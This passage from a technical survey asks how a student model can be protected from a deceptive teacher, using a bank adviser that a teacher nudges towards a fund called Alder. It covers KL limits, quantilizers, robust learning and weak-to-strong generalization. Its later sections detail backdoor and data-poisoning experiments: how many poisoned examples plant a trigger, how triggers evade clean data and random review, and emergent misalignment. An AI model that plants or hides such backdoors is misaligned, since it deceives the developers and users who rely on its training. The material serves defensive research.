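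A strict limit on every token prevents that, but small increases at many tokens can still add up. A limit of 0.01 nats per token lets a continuation with a probability of one in a million rise to about 0.16%. If the bad advice could begin with that probability at any of the 500 tokens, the chance that it begins somewhere is about 54%.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 Taylor proposed a rule whose cap doesn't depend on the size of the scores. A *quantilizer* ranks the reference policy's possible answers by score and picks at random from the top share $q$, keeping their relative probabilities. For every answer $y$,

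$$\pi_q(y \mid x) \le \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{q}.$$

With $q = 0.1$, the probability of the one-in-a-million act can rise to at most ten in a million. The teacher controls only the ranking, so it gains nothing by giving extreme scores. To approximate this, the bank could draw 100 answers from the reference model, have the teacher rank them, and choose one of the top ten at random.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Taylor's work, states that the expected harm from using a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that from using the reference policy. This bound holds for any kind of harm, including kinds that nobody thought to measure. Quantilizers achieve the highest expected score of any rule that offers such a guarantee.

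The cap applies to one choice at a time. If the adviser quantilizes each of ten replies separately at $q = 0.1$, a particular sequence of ten replies can become $10^{10}$ times more likely. This matters when the harm comes from the sequence, as when each reply nudges a customer further towards Alder. Retraining causes a similar problem. If the bank trains a new reference model on the selected answers and repeats the process, six rounds raise the cap on the one-in-a-million act to 100%.

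*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compared quantilizers with agents that maximised a flawed score in three simulated games. The maximisers exploited the flaw every time. For example, a car rewarded for moving right stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish. Quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. They learned only from samples of human play, and they reproduced the top-scoring share imperfectly. The theoretical guarantee also requires a limit on how far the score can underrate an answer. Carey proves that without this limit, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

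### When the reference policy is a prediction

All these limits are relative to the reference policy, which in practice is usually a language model that has learned to predict what people write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to such a model doesn't keep a student close to the people the model imitates.

KL divergence differs from an ordinary distance in that two policies can both be close to a third without being close to each other. Suppose the bank's advisers never tell a customer to put everything in Alder, but a model of them does so in 0.1% of its answers. The advisers' divergence from the model is only 0.001 nats, and a student that copies the model has zero divergence from it. Yet the student's divergence from the advisers is infinite, because it sometimes gives advice they never give. A teacher can then amplify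 the model's error, raising its rate in the student from 0.1% to as much as 0.7% at $\beta = 0.5$.

A careful predictor makes such errors by design, because in a new situation it can't rule out behaviour it hasn't seen. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal predictor that considers every rule a computer could follow and halves a rule's weight for each extra bit in its program. For any rule that fits the advisers' record, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, such as the bank's first customer aged 115, and then pursues the highest score. Both rules fit the record equally well. If the second rule's program is 20 bits longer, its weight is about a millionth of the first's.

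Once the event happens, a student can therefore behave like the twin indefinitely while drifting by at most about 14 nats in total. At $\beta = 0.1$, this drift lowers its score by at most about 1.4 points, which a student that can gain a point per reply recovers in two replies. More data about the advisers barely helps. As the data grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it does so extremely slowly.

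They tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The trained model plays a tutor in a 256-token conversation, and the original Mixtral plays the pupil and serves as the reference policy. The tutor earns a reward when the pupil's replies sound positive. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns half a point, so the tutor collects steady rewards if both it and the pupil stay silent.

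With a total allowance of 20 nats, the tutor learned to fall silent, using most of the allowance on the first few empty turns. Further silence used almost none, because Mixtral itself then predicted more empty turns. An allowance of 10 nats produced a weaker version of the same habit. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the original Mixtral above the 20-nat tutor 89% of the time and above the 10-nat tutor 85% of the time.

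Longer conversations didn't weaken the effect. With the same total divergence allowed, empty turns were about as frequent as in shorter conversations at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, although the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think in terms of total divergence. They also show that a limit on total variation distance would be worse, because the student would move all the permitted probability to the highest-scoring acts. A limit of 0.1 would let the one-in-a-million act reach a probability of 10%, even with a perfectly trustworthy reference policy.

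The experiment supports only some steps of the theory. Nobody can run the ideal predictor, and the proof relies on high-scoring behaviour being simple, whereas Mixtral's silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high score. Scores often stay reliable in situations too unfamiliar for a model to predict normal behaviour from examples. A chess program can win with moves that no person would play, and the score still correctly records a win. This weakens one reply to the theory, which is that if a score is reliable in a new situation, that situation probably resembles familiar ones closely enough for the model to predict normal behaviour too. The reply is even weaker with a deceptive teacher, because the score is then unreliable everywhere.

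Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic reference policy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the advisers and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can sum to less than one, and the remainder is the chance that the system asks a person for help. The consensus method of Narang and colleagues does much the same across data sources, but rescales the probabilities to sum to one. As long as the set includes a correct model of the advisers, a student within 10 nats of Cohen and colleagues' policy is also within 10 nats of the advisers. No one knows how to compute this policy efficiently for a language model.

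### Penalties in recent distillation methods

Developers of distillation methods already use both kinds of anchor, mostly to keep training stable. Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, combined them after finding that on-policy distillation can collapse. Their students, trained on mathematics problems, began to repeat themselves. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the teacher gave it high probability and therefore high scores. Training amplified this flaw in an honest teacher's scoring, and within about 30 steps nearly all answers ran on until they hit the length limit.

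To prevent this, Luo and colleagues pair each student answer with a correct "golden" solution to the same problem and penalise KL divergence from a reference policy. The students' accuracy was 7.2% higher on average than with ordinary on-policy distillation. Every problem has a golden solution, so the trusted data has no gaps in coverage, but the mixture bound still doesn't apply because the teacher scores answers instead of writing them. Suppose the golden answers never recommend Alder, the teacher recommends it 99% of the time, and both parts of the loss have equal weight. Without the KL penalty, the student recommends Alder 72% of the time rather than 50%. If the teacher's odds of recommending Alder are a million to one in favour, the student recommends it 91% of the time.

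In *OmniOPD*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the teacher check ten 50-token stretches of each answer, chosen where the student is least certain, and use a penalty to tie the remaining tokens to the student's initial policy. They prove that the total divergence over the unchecked tokens is at most the fall in the teacher's part of the loss, divided by $\beta$. They set $\beta$ to 0.1, so each unit of that fall allows up to 10 nats of divergence. The penalty doesn't cover the 500 checked tokens, where the teacher steers the student, and it uses the reversed direction of the divergence, which penalises rare acts only lightly.

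Other methods measure drift from a reference that moves. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a penalty for drifting from a copy of the student that is refreshed at intervals. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps each update close to the policy that produced the latest batch of answers. In *Trust-Region Behavior Blending for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the system that generates the practice text may shift towards the teacher, but only within a set divergence from the current student.

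These limits slow a teacher down but don't restrict where the student ends up. With the usual penalty at $\beta = 0.5$, the teacher can multiply the odds of an act by another 7.4 at each refresh. If training converges between refreshes, an act that starts with a one-in-a-million probability reaches 55% after seven rounds.

A "trust region", the name for the permitted zone in many of these methods, isn't always defined by closeness to something the developer trusts. In *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026), it consists of text written by the teacher, which the student learns to imitate before continuing with its own text. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) does set a fixed limit, summed over tokens, but on how far the teacher may move from its own starting point, so a teacher that was deceptive from the start would satisfy it.

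### One network for every prompt

Both bounds assume that the student can set its response to each prompt separately. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) makes this explicit in its proof of the KL formula, which splits the objective into a separate problem for each prompt. A neural network can't set its responses separately, because it uses the same weights for every prompt.

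In an extreme case, the network can't distinguish retirees from students. Suppose the bank's advisers write 900 answers to students and never mention Alder, while the teacher writes 100 answers to retirees and always recommends it. Under the mixture formula, the network would recommend Alder to every retiree and no students. Instead, it recommends Alder to 10% of each group. Sharing weights therefore protects most retirees but harms some students, even though the teacher wrote no answers to students.

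The KL cap can fail in a similar way. Suppose training adjusts a single weight, which affects the log-odds of recommending Alder twice as strongly for retirees as for other customers. If retirees are rare, training will set the weight to suit everyone else. When the teacher's scores raise the odds of recommending Alder to other customers by the maximum factor of $e^{10}$, the odds for retirees rise by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

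A weaker guarantee still holds. Training starts from the reference policy, which has zero penalty, so a successfully trained student must do at least as well as that policy on the penalised objective. The student's average divergence over the training prompts is therefore at most $R/\beta$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ this limit is 10 nats, which would by itself let the probability of the one-in-a-million act rise to 76%. The guarantee does not cover prompts outside the training data.

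Experiments show that both harmful training and a penalty on drift can affect a model's answers to prompts outside the training data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned open models on insecure code or on bad legal, medical or security advice. Such training can cause *emergent misalignment*, in which a model gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. A KL penalty largely prevented this spread, even though the researchers computed it only on the fine-tuning data. But it also stopped the models from learning the narrow bad behaviour, and it hindered them on a harmless arithmetic task that required departing from their earlier behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a little more training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread.

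They also mixed in ordinary helpful answers, from 1% to 50% of the data. Randomly chosen answers gave only moderate protection and made the models less coherent. The best results overall came from answers that an aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did. In a network with shared weights, trusted data can thus protect behaviour on prompts it doesn't cover, but the choice of examples matters as well as their number. In some experiments, clean data even strengthened a backdoor.

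## Theory: what trusted examples fix and what they leave to the teacher

Trusted answers about one group of customers can protect another group only if the network treats the two alike in some respect. The extent of that protection is easiest to see in a linear student, which multiplies each feature of a prompt by a weight and adds the results.

### Directions the data never touches

Suppose the bank's adviser uses two features of each customer. The first, $x_1$, is appetite for risk, from −1 for the most cautious customers to 1 for the boldest. The second, $x_2$, is 1 for retirees and 0 for everyone else. The adviser computes the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and recommends Alder if it is positive and the index fund if it is negative. In the correct rule, $w_1$ is 2 and $w_2$ is 0, so only appetite for risk matters. Both weights start at zero.

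All the trusted answers concern customers who still work. Under squared loss, an example with features $x$ and label $y$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,(w \cdot x - y)\,x,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The change is always a multiple of $x$. Since $x_2$ is 0 in every trusted example, the trusted data brings $w_1$ to 2 and never moves $w_2$. The teacher then adds one example, a retiree with a middling appetite for risk ($x_1 = 0$) and a label of 5, which brings $w_2$ to 5.

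| Customer | Score without the teacher | Score with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Bold worker | 2 | 2 |
| Cautious worker | −2 | −2 |
| Cautious retiree | −2 | 3 |

The loss on the trusted data is zero in both columns, so the bank can't prevent this by giving that loss more weight.

Covering both features isn't enough either. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were equal in every trusted example, the data would fix only the sum of the weights, and the teacher could choose 10 and −8 as freely as 2 and 0. In general, $n$ trusted labels fix at most $n$ directions, or combinations of weights. A linear student with a billion weights and 5,000 trusted labels has at least 999,995,000 free directions, though many may hardly affect the student's answer to any prompt a customer would write. Thin coverage also constrains the teacher only weakly. If one trusted answer in 10,000 concerned a retiree, moving $w_2$ from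 0 to 5 would add only 0.0025 to the average trusted loss.

Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, prove a matching result for a linear classifier that learns from a teacher's probabilities. If the student starts with weights $w_0$ and the teacher has weights $w_*$, training ends at

$$\hat w = w_0 + P_X(w_* - w_0),$$

where $P_X$ keeps only the part of the gap that lies in directions the training prompts span. In every other direction the student keeps its starting weights. A bank that chooses the prompts itself therefore limits the teacher to the directions those prompts span, and pretraining settles the rest.

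Dang and colleagues give a similar formula for a student too small to represent every rule, in which the student learns only the part of the gap that it can represent. The formula is exact when the teacher's labels depend only on features the student has. Otherwise, the student may attribute a label to the wrong feature. Suppose the adviser has no feature for retirement, and its only example is a cautious retiree with a label of 3. It will set $w_1$ to −3 and recommend Alder to every cautious customer, retired or not.

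The same paper reports experiments in which students with 1.5 to 8 billion weights learned from stronger models' answers to mathematics problems. Each student trained on answers to which it already assigned either high or low probability. After five passes through the data, the largest student did better with the low-probability answers on nine of ten tests, and the smallest did better with them on none. The teachers were honest, but a larger student would presumably also learn more from a dishonest teacher whose answers it was unlikely to give itself.

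### When most of the data is untrusted

So far the bank has known which answers to trust. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies a harder case, where only a fraction $\alpha$ of the data is real, nobody has marked which part, and an adversary may have written the rest.

Suppose the bank has 10,000 answers for retirees and $\alpha$ is 0.2, so 2,000 answers are real. These recommend the index fund. The teacher writes the other 8,000 in four blocks of 2,000, which recommend Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood in the same style as the real ones. No method can identify the real block from this data. But the five blocks make up all 10,000 answers, so a list of their five recommendations must contain the right one. Producing a short list with at least one good answer is called *list-decodable learning*, and the list usually needs about $1/\alpha$ candidates.

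A real adversary needn't write tidy blocks. It could scatter its answers between the candidates to blur them together. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant show that this gains it only so much, because fake data that resembles the real data can shift an estimate only a little, and fake data that differs a lot forms a separate cluster. When the task is to estimate the averages of $d$ quantities with standard deviation at most $\sigma$, their algorithm returns on the order of $1/\alpha$ candidates. At least one is within about

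$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}}$$

of the truth, up to a constant. For $\alpha = 0.2$ this is $3.4\sigma$, however many quantities there are. With 1,000 quantities, a single real example is typically about $32\sigma$ from the truth.

The results for classification are weaker, which is discouraging for a bank that wants to sort good advice from bad. For a linear classifier, the general bound is essentially vacuous because a student with all its weights at zero could satisfy it.

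### Using a few verified examples to choose

In *semi-verified learning*, the learner also has a few examples that someone has verified. The number of verified examples needed to choose from a list of candidates grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. If each one rules out half the remaining candidates, about three are enough for a list of five. In the example with five funds, one verified answer about a retiree is enough to choose.

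Candidates that rarely disagree are much harder to choose between. Suppose the teacher writes a block that matches the honest advice except on one prompt in 10,000. A few random verified answers would almost certainly miss such a prompt, just as random tests do. The list might not separate the two candidates either, since it is only guaranteed to contain one that is close to the truth. If the bank can find prompts on which its candidates disagree, it should ask its advisers about those. Each clear answer then rules out at least one candidate, so choosing among five candidates takes at most four questions.

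The real share can be tiny if each source supplies several related judgements. In *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017), each reviewer rates $r$ randomly chosen products as suitable or unsuitable, and honest reviewers get each rating wrong with probability $p$. Meister and Valiant prove that a learner can recover nearly all the correct ratings if the honest share satisfies

$$\alpha > \frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}.$$

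With ten ratings per reviewer, more than 1 in 1,024 reviewers must be honest if honest reviewers make no mistakes, and more than 1 in 357 if they get 10% of ratings wrong. The learner also needs some verified ratings, but how many it needs does not depend on the number of products.

The case of two ratings per reviewer shows why this works. Any two products have four possible patterns of ratings. If more than a quarter of reviewers are honest and accurate, the correct pattern makes up more than a quarter of the ratings for that pair. Some other pattern must make up less than a quarter, so the learner can rule it out. After the learner does this for every pair, only a few substantially different sets of ratings remain, and it uses the verified ratings to choose one. If exactly a quarter of reviewers are honest, the others can make all four patterns equally common, and the data contains no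 information.

The method needs more than $n^r$ reviewers for $n$ products, where $r$ is the number of ratings each reviewer gives. For 1,000 products, that is more than a million reviewers with two ratings each, or more than $10^{30}$ with ten. The method may also miss isolated exceptions. Meister and Valiant describe a case in which all but at most $r-1$ products are suitable, and nobody can reliably find the exceptions without verifying a number of products proportional to $n$. A teacher could exploit this to slip one bad fund into a list of 1,000 sound ones.

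### When untrusted data is worth using

A developer with some trusted data might do better to discard the rest. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, analyse a learner that knows each example's probability of being corrupt. For the average of a bounded quantity, the lowest squared error it can guarantee is, up to constants,

$$\min_t \left(\frac{1}{N(t)} + t^2\right),$$

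where $N(t)$ is the number of examples whose probability of corruption is at most $t$. The first term falls as the learner uses more data, and the second rises as it accepts worse data.

Suppose the bank has 100 trusted examples and a million from the teacher. With the trusted examples alone, the formula gives 0.01. Adding the teacher's data gives about 0.04 if 20% of that data is corrupt and 0.0025 if 5% is, so the data is worth adding only in the second case. With $k$ trusted examples, the break-even corruption rate is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 1.4% for 5,000 examples.

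Untrusted data is more useful when there are many quantities to estimate. For $d$ normally distributed quantities, Chaudhuri and colleagues replace the first term with $d/N(t)$, so with 5,000 trusted examples and 1,000 quantities the break-even rate rises to about 45%. They don't know whether this formula is the best possible, because their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, about 32 here.

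A longer list can also make the answer more accurate. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that to get within $\varepsilon$ standard deviations of the average of normally distributed data, the list must have a length of about

$$L = \exp\left(\frac{c\,\ln^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

for some constant $c$. If $c$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the list has about 13 candidates at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 32,000 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

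Choosing from the longer list takes on the order of $\ln L/\varepsilon^2$ trusted examples, or about 41, while estimating 1,000 quantities to the same accuracy from trusted data alone would take about 4,000. But the guarantee for Chen and colleagues' algorithm requires, up to constants, about $d^{\ln L} + e^L$ untrusted examples. The first term is around $10^{31}$ here, and the second is far larger. Chen and colleagues describe the best achievable rates for semi-verified learning as an open question.

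### A student that improves on its teacher

Some students resist a teacher's errors without any trusted data, because pretraining gave them good features. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the experiment that started this line of work, in which a GPT-4-level model learned only from a GPT-2-level model's labels. The student outperformed its teacher, an effect called *weak-to-strong generalization*, and recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them.

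Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove an inequality that accounts for it. Let $g$ be the correct rule, $T$ the rule behind the teacher's labels and $S$ the rule the student learns, and let $\|\cdot\|^2$ be the average squared difference over the training prompts. Then

$$\|S-g\|^2 \le \|T-g\|^2 - \|S-T\|^2.$$

The student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher's labels. For example, if the teacher's error is 0.20 and the disagreement rate is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

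The proof treats the three rules as the corners of a triangle. Training produces $S$, the rule closest to $T$ among those the student can represent. The theorem requires this class of rules to include $g$ and to be *convex*, meaning that a blend of any two rules in the class is also in it. A small step from $S$ towards $g$ therefore stays in the class. If the angle at $S$ were less than 90 degrees, such a step could end closer to $T$, which is impossible because $S$ is already the closest rule. So the angle is at least 90 degrees. Pythagoras's theorem gives $\|T-g\|^2$ as the sum of the squares of the other two sides when the angle is exactly 90 degrees, and a wider angle makes $\|T-g\|^2$ larger than that sum.

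The proof doesn't depend on why the teacher makes errors, so the inequality also holds for a deceptive teacher. But such a teacher can choose errors that the student can represent. In the two-feature example, its labels follow the rule $2x_1 + 5x_2$. The labels' squared error is 25 on every prompt about retirees, but if those are 0.8% of the training prompts, the average is only $0.008 \times 25 = 0.20$. The student can reproduce this rule exactly, so the disagreement is zero and the student takes on the whole error.

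For a linear student, *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) turns the inequality into an exact split of the teacher's error. The student filters out the part that no rule in its class can express and inherits the rest. A more accurate teacher can therefore leave the student with a larger error. For example, if one teacher has an error of 0.20 and the student filters out 0.15 of it, the student inherits 0.05. If another teacher has an error of only 0.10 but the student can express all of it, the student inherits the full 0.10.

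### Where the inequality fails

The inequality only covers prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts. Suppose pretraining left $w_2$ at 5, the training prompts include no retirees, and the teacher is honest and perfectly accurate. The student has no error on the training prompts, but $w_2$ stays at 5. In use, the student therefore has a squared error of 25 on every retiree, while its teacher has none.

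The inequality also requires the class of rules to be convex. Suppose the adviser can only recommend Alder always (1) or never (0), the right answer is never, and the teacher's label is 0.6. The label is closer to 1, so the student always recommends Alder. Its squared error is 1, although the inequality would cap it at $0.36 - 0.16 = 0.20$. Training only a network's last linear layer gives a convex class, but training all the weights generally doesn't. In some experiments by Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, the relationship roughly held even for nonconvex classes.

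Language models also rarely train on squared loss. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the inequality to classification, with KL divergence in place of squared distance. The proof requires the student to minimise its own divergence from the teacher, as in on-policy distillation. Ordinary training on a teacher's labels minimises the divergence in the other direction, so the proof doesn't cover it. To get a convex class, Mulgund and Pabbaraju train a blend of $k$ classifiers on top of the network, which adds an error term that vanishes as $k$ grows. In their experiments, 100 classifiers were enough for the gain to follow the disagreement closely.

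Such inequalities also assume that the student can represent the correct rule. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) criticises this assumption and points out that the inequalities don't explain why the effect usually needs a larger student. When Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur had the better model teach the worse one in a simulation, the disagreement between student and teacher measured how much less accurate the student was than its teacher. The bank's teacher is stronger than its student, so disagreement between them may only mean that the student has failed to learn good advice.

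### Which errors students copy

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur tested the inequality on real data by having small transformers teach a larger one to predict the properties of molecules. In one dataset, the student's error was higher than the inequality allows for all eight teachers, by 0.04 to 0.17 on errors of 1.07 to 1.24. A second version of their theorem allows for this by adding terms for limited data and for a student that can't quite represent the truth. The inequality was still useful for ranking, since the student with the lowest predicted error also had the lowest actual error.

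How long the student trains affects how much it copies. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) combines bounds with tests on language models and warns that too much training makes a student overfit its teacher's labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* notes that earlier explanations relied on stopping early, on a student with more capacity, or on stronger or different regularisation (penalties that keep the student's rule simple). It instead analyses a linear student trained to convergence on the same class of rules as its teacher. Students also copy misaligned teachers incompletely. Askin and colleagues found that these students became more misaligned but did not reach their teacher's rate of misalignment.

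The student's existing knowledge also matters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% and reach 75%. It attributes the gain to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model knows things the other doesn't. The researchers examined this on 12 pairs of language models and 15 tasks. If this explanation is right, a teacher from the student's own model family is a poor choice, because the student is less likely to know the right answer where the teacher is wrong.

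Students can also end up worse than a weak teacher. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a teacher on ordinary photographs and had it label corrupted ones, covering 19 kinds of corruption. They trained and tested the student on the same kind of corruption, yet for 11 of the 19 kinds it was less accurate than its teacher. This doesn't contradict the inequality, which concerns squared error, not accuracy, but it shows that a strong student may have little protection when its teacher labels unfamiliar material.

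Their remedy uses several teachers. The student first trains on examples that all the teachers label the same way, then learns how much weight to give each teacher. The student usually gave the most weight to the best teacher without being told which one it was. In preference training, the method did 33% better than the best alternative. Like the consensus method of Narang and colleagues, it would fail if the teachers were copies of one deceptive model, because the student would first learn the false labels they share.

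Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study teachers with a systematic bias, such as one that recognises cows partly by the pasture behind them and so tends to get a minority group, cows in a desert, wrong. In their linear model, given enough labels, the student always outperforms the teacher if the minority's share is the same in the teacher's training data and the data it labels. If the shares differ, the student can fail to improve on the teacher even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows. For example, if the minority made up 5% of the teacher's training data, the squared difference is 16 times as large when the teacher labels data with a 45% minority share as when it labels data with a 15% share.

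Liu and colleagues improved the results by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss less sensitive to wrong labels. This worked across ten pairs of models on several sets of images. But the method relies on the student being less confident where the labels are wrong, and if the teacher recommended Alder to every retiree, the adviser would have no reason for doubt.

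## Experiments: how many bad examples it takes

In the theory of preference training, a larger dataset protects a student only if the extra data contradicts the teacher's target. But under the Lethal Dose Conjecture, the number of bad examples the best learner can tolerate grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Researchers who tampered with pretraining data used to make a similar assumption, that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that share is about 155,000 documents of ordinary length.

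### The same 250 documents at every size

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which uses computing power efficiently, and also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents into each dataset in which a trigger phrase came just before random tokens. The goal was for the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normally otherwise.

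They measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged. The rise exceeded 200 in models of every size with 250 or 500 bad documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens in the smallest model's standard dataset and 0.00016% in the largest model's. Models of different sizes also learned the behaviour after similar numbers of bad documents, although by then the larger ones had trained on far more clean text.

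Larger models learn from fewer examples, which might have offset the dilution of the bad examples. But when Souly and colleagues kept the model the same and varied only the amount of clean text, over a fourfold range, success still depended on the number of bad examples. They found the same when they taught Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger, and varied the share of bad examples from 0.1% to 5%. The model needed more bad examples only when many fell in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update of its weights. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

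### Fine-tuning

A teacher is more likely to supply fine-tuning data than raw pretraining text, and the number of bad examples mattered most there too. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German, the success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 bad examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

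The number needed does seem to grow slightly. For the Llama runs, they fitted the success rate with

$$0.86\, n^{-0.86^{b}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $b$ the number of bad examples. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 bad examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in one of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same range of data. The learning rate had a much larger effect. In a dataset of 1,000, lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number that GPT-3.5 Turbo needed from 20 to 90.

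So few bad examples are hard to catch by sampling. If the bank's teacher wrote 100,000 answers and planted a triggered behaviour in 90 of them, a reviewer who read 500 at random would have about a 64% chance of seeing none of the 90.

### What later clean training removes

Clean data had more effect when it came after the bad data than when the two were mixed. Further clean pretraining slowly weakened Pythia's switch to German. Different mixtures had all brought the behaviour's success rate close to 100%, but it then faded at different speeds. Souly and colleagues could not explain the difference. When they put all of Llama's bad examples at the start of fine-tuning, the success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples.

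Examples that contradicted the behaviour worked faster. After 100 German questions with English answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate fell below 30%, though not to zero. About 2,000 such examples almost eliminated the behaviour in Pythia. The people who designed these corrections knew what behaviour they were trying to remove, but a bank with a deceptive teacher would not. Also, if the teacher supplies the last stage of training, no clean training follows it.

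### Simple behaviours only

Gibberish and a change of language are easy to measure and probably easy to learn. Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, limits the claim to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more complex triggered behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. With 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens, the behaviour appeared on only about 1.4% of test prompts after ordinary post-training, so the figure of 250 does not apply to every behaviour. In the 161 fine-tuning runs of *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), whether a model learned a triggered behaviour again depended on the number of bad examples rather than their share of the training data, but no run with fewer than 750 bad examples succeeded.

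The number of bad examples needed therefore depends on the behaviour and the training settings. In all these experiments, adding clean data barely changes it.

### Count or share

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a different rule for a fondness for Catholicism, a general preference with no trigger. How strongly the student picked it up depended on the share of examples that came from the teacher, not the number. A mixture of 2,000 examples from the teacher and 3,000 clean ones passed on the preference as strongly as a mixture of 4,000 and 6,000.

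General misalignment also seems to rise with the share of bad examples, though less consistently. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that when a model learns from a mixture of correct and incorrect answers, how misaligned it becomes depends on the fraction that are incorrect. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on mixtures of insecure code and harmless data, then asked them general questions under a system prompt about coding. As the share of insecure code rose from 20% to 90%, GPT-4.1's rate of misaligned answers rose from 31.2% to 43.3%, but GPT-4o's rose only from 22.3% to 25.0%. On some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code.

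The mixture bound suggests why a trigger would matter. If no clean example contains the trigger, the teacher keeps its full weight on triggered prompts however large the dataset is, and needs only enough examples for the student to learn the pattern. A general bias shows up on ordinary prompts, where every clean answer weakens it.

Suppose 500 answers recommend Alder to savers of all kinds. They make up 5% of a dataset of 10,000 answers about savings, but only 0.5% of one with 100,000. If they instead recommend Alder only to customers who mention a certain village, and no other answers involve that village, they make up 100% of the relevant data at either dataset size.

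Souly's and Draganov's teams used different models, behaviours and data, so comparing their results can't establish this explanation. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) ran a closer comparison with 1,500 examples of risky financial advice. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and had an AI judge count misaligned answers to general questions. Before fine-tuning, 4.8% of the model's answers were misaligned.

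| Risky advice | Clean examples | Misaligned with the trigger | Misaligned without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0 | – | 19–25% |
| No trigger | 30,000 | – | 3.4–6.4% |
| Trigger in every example | 30,000 | 49–54% | 3.3–5.4% |

The same clean data that removed a general tendency to give misaligned answers did not remove one that depended on a trigger. The trigger in these runs was a system prompt that called the model evil, whose meaning might have encouraged bad answers. But a meaningless tag also worked as a trigger. With 6,000 risky examples and the same amount of clean data, 39% to 44% of answers were misaligned when the tag was present and at most 3.6% when it was absent.

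### Clean data that creates a backdoor

In other experiments, Clarke and colleagues found that a triggered behaviour appeared only after they added clean data. They told a teacher to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no words, so any German the student picked up from them would be subliminal learning. A student trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered an ordinary question in German, even when Michael asked it.

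Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users, without the instruction to use German. The new student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

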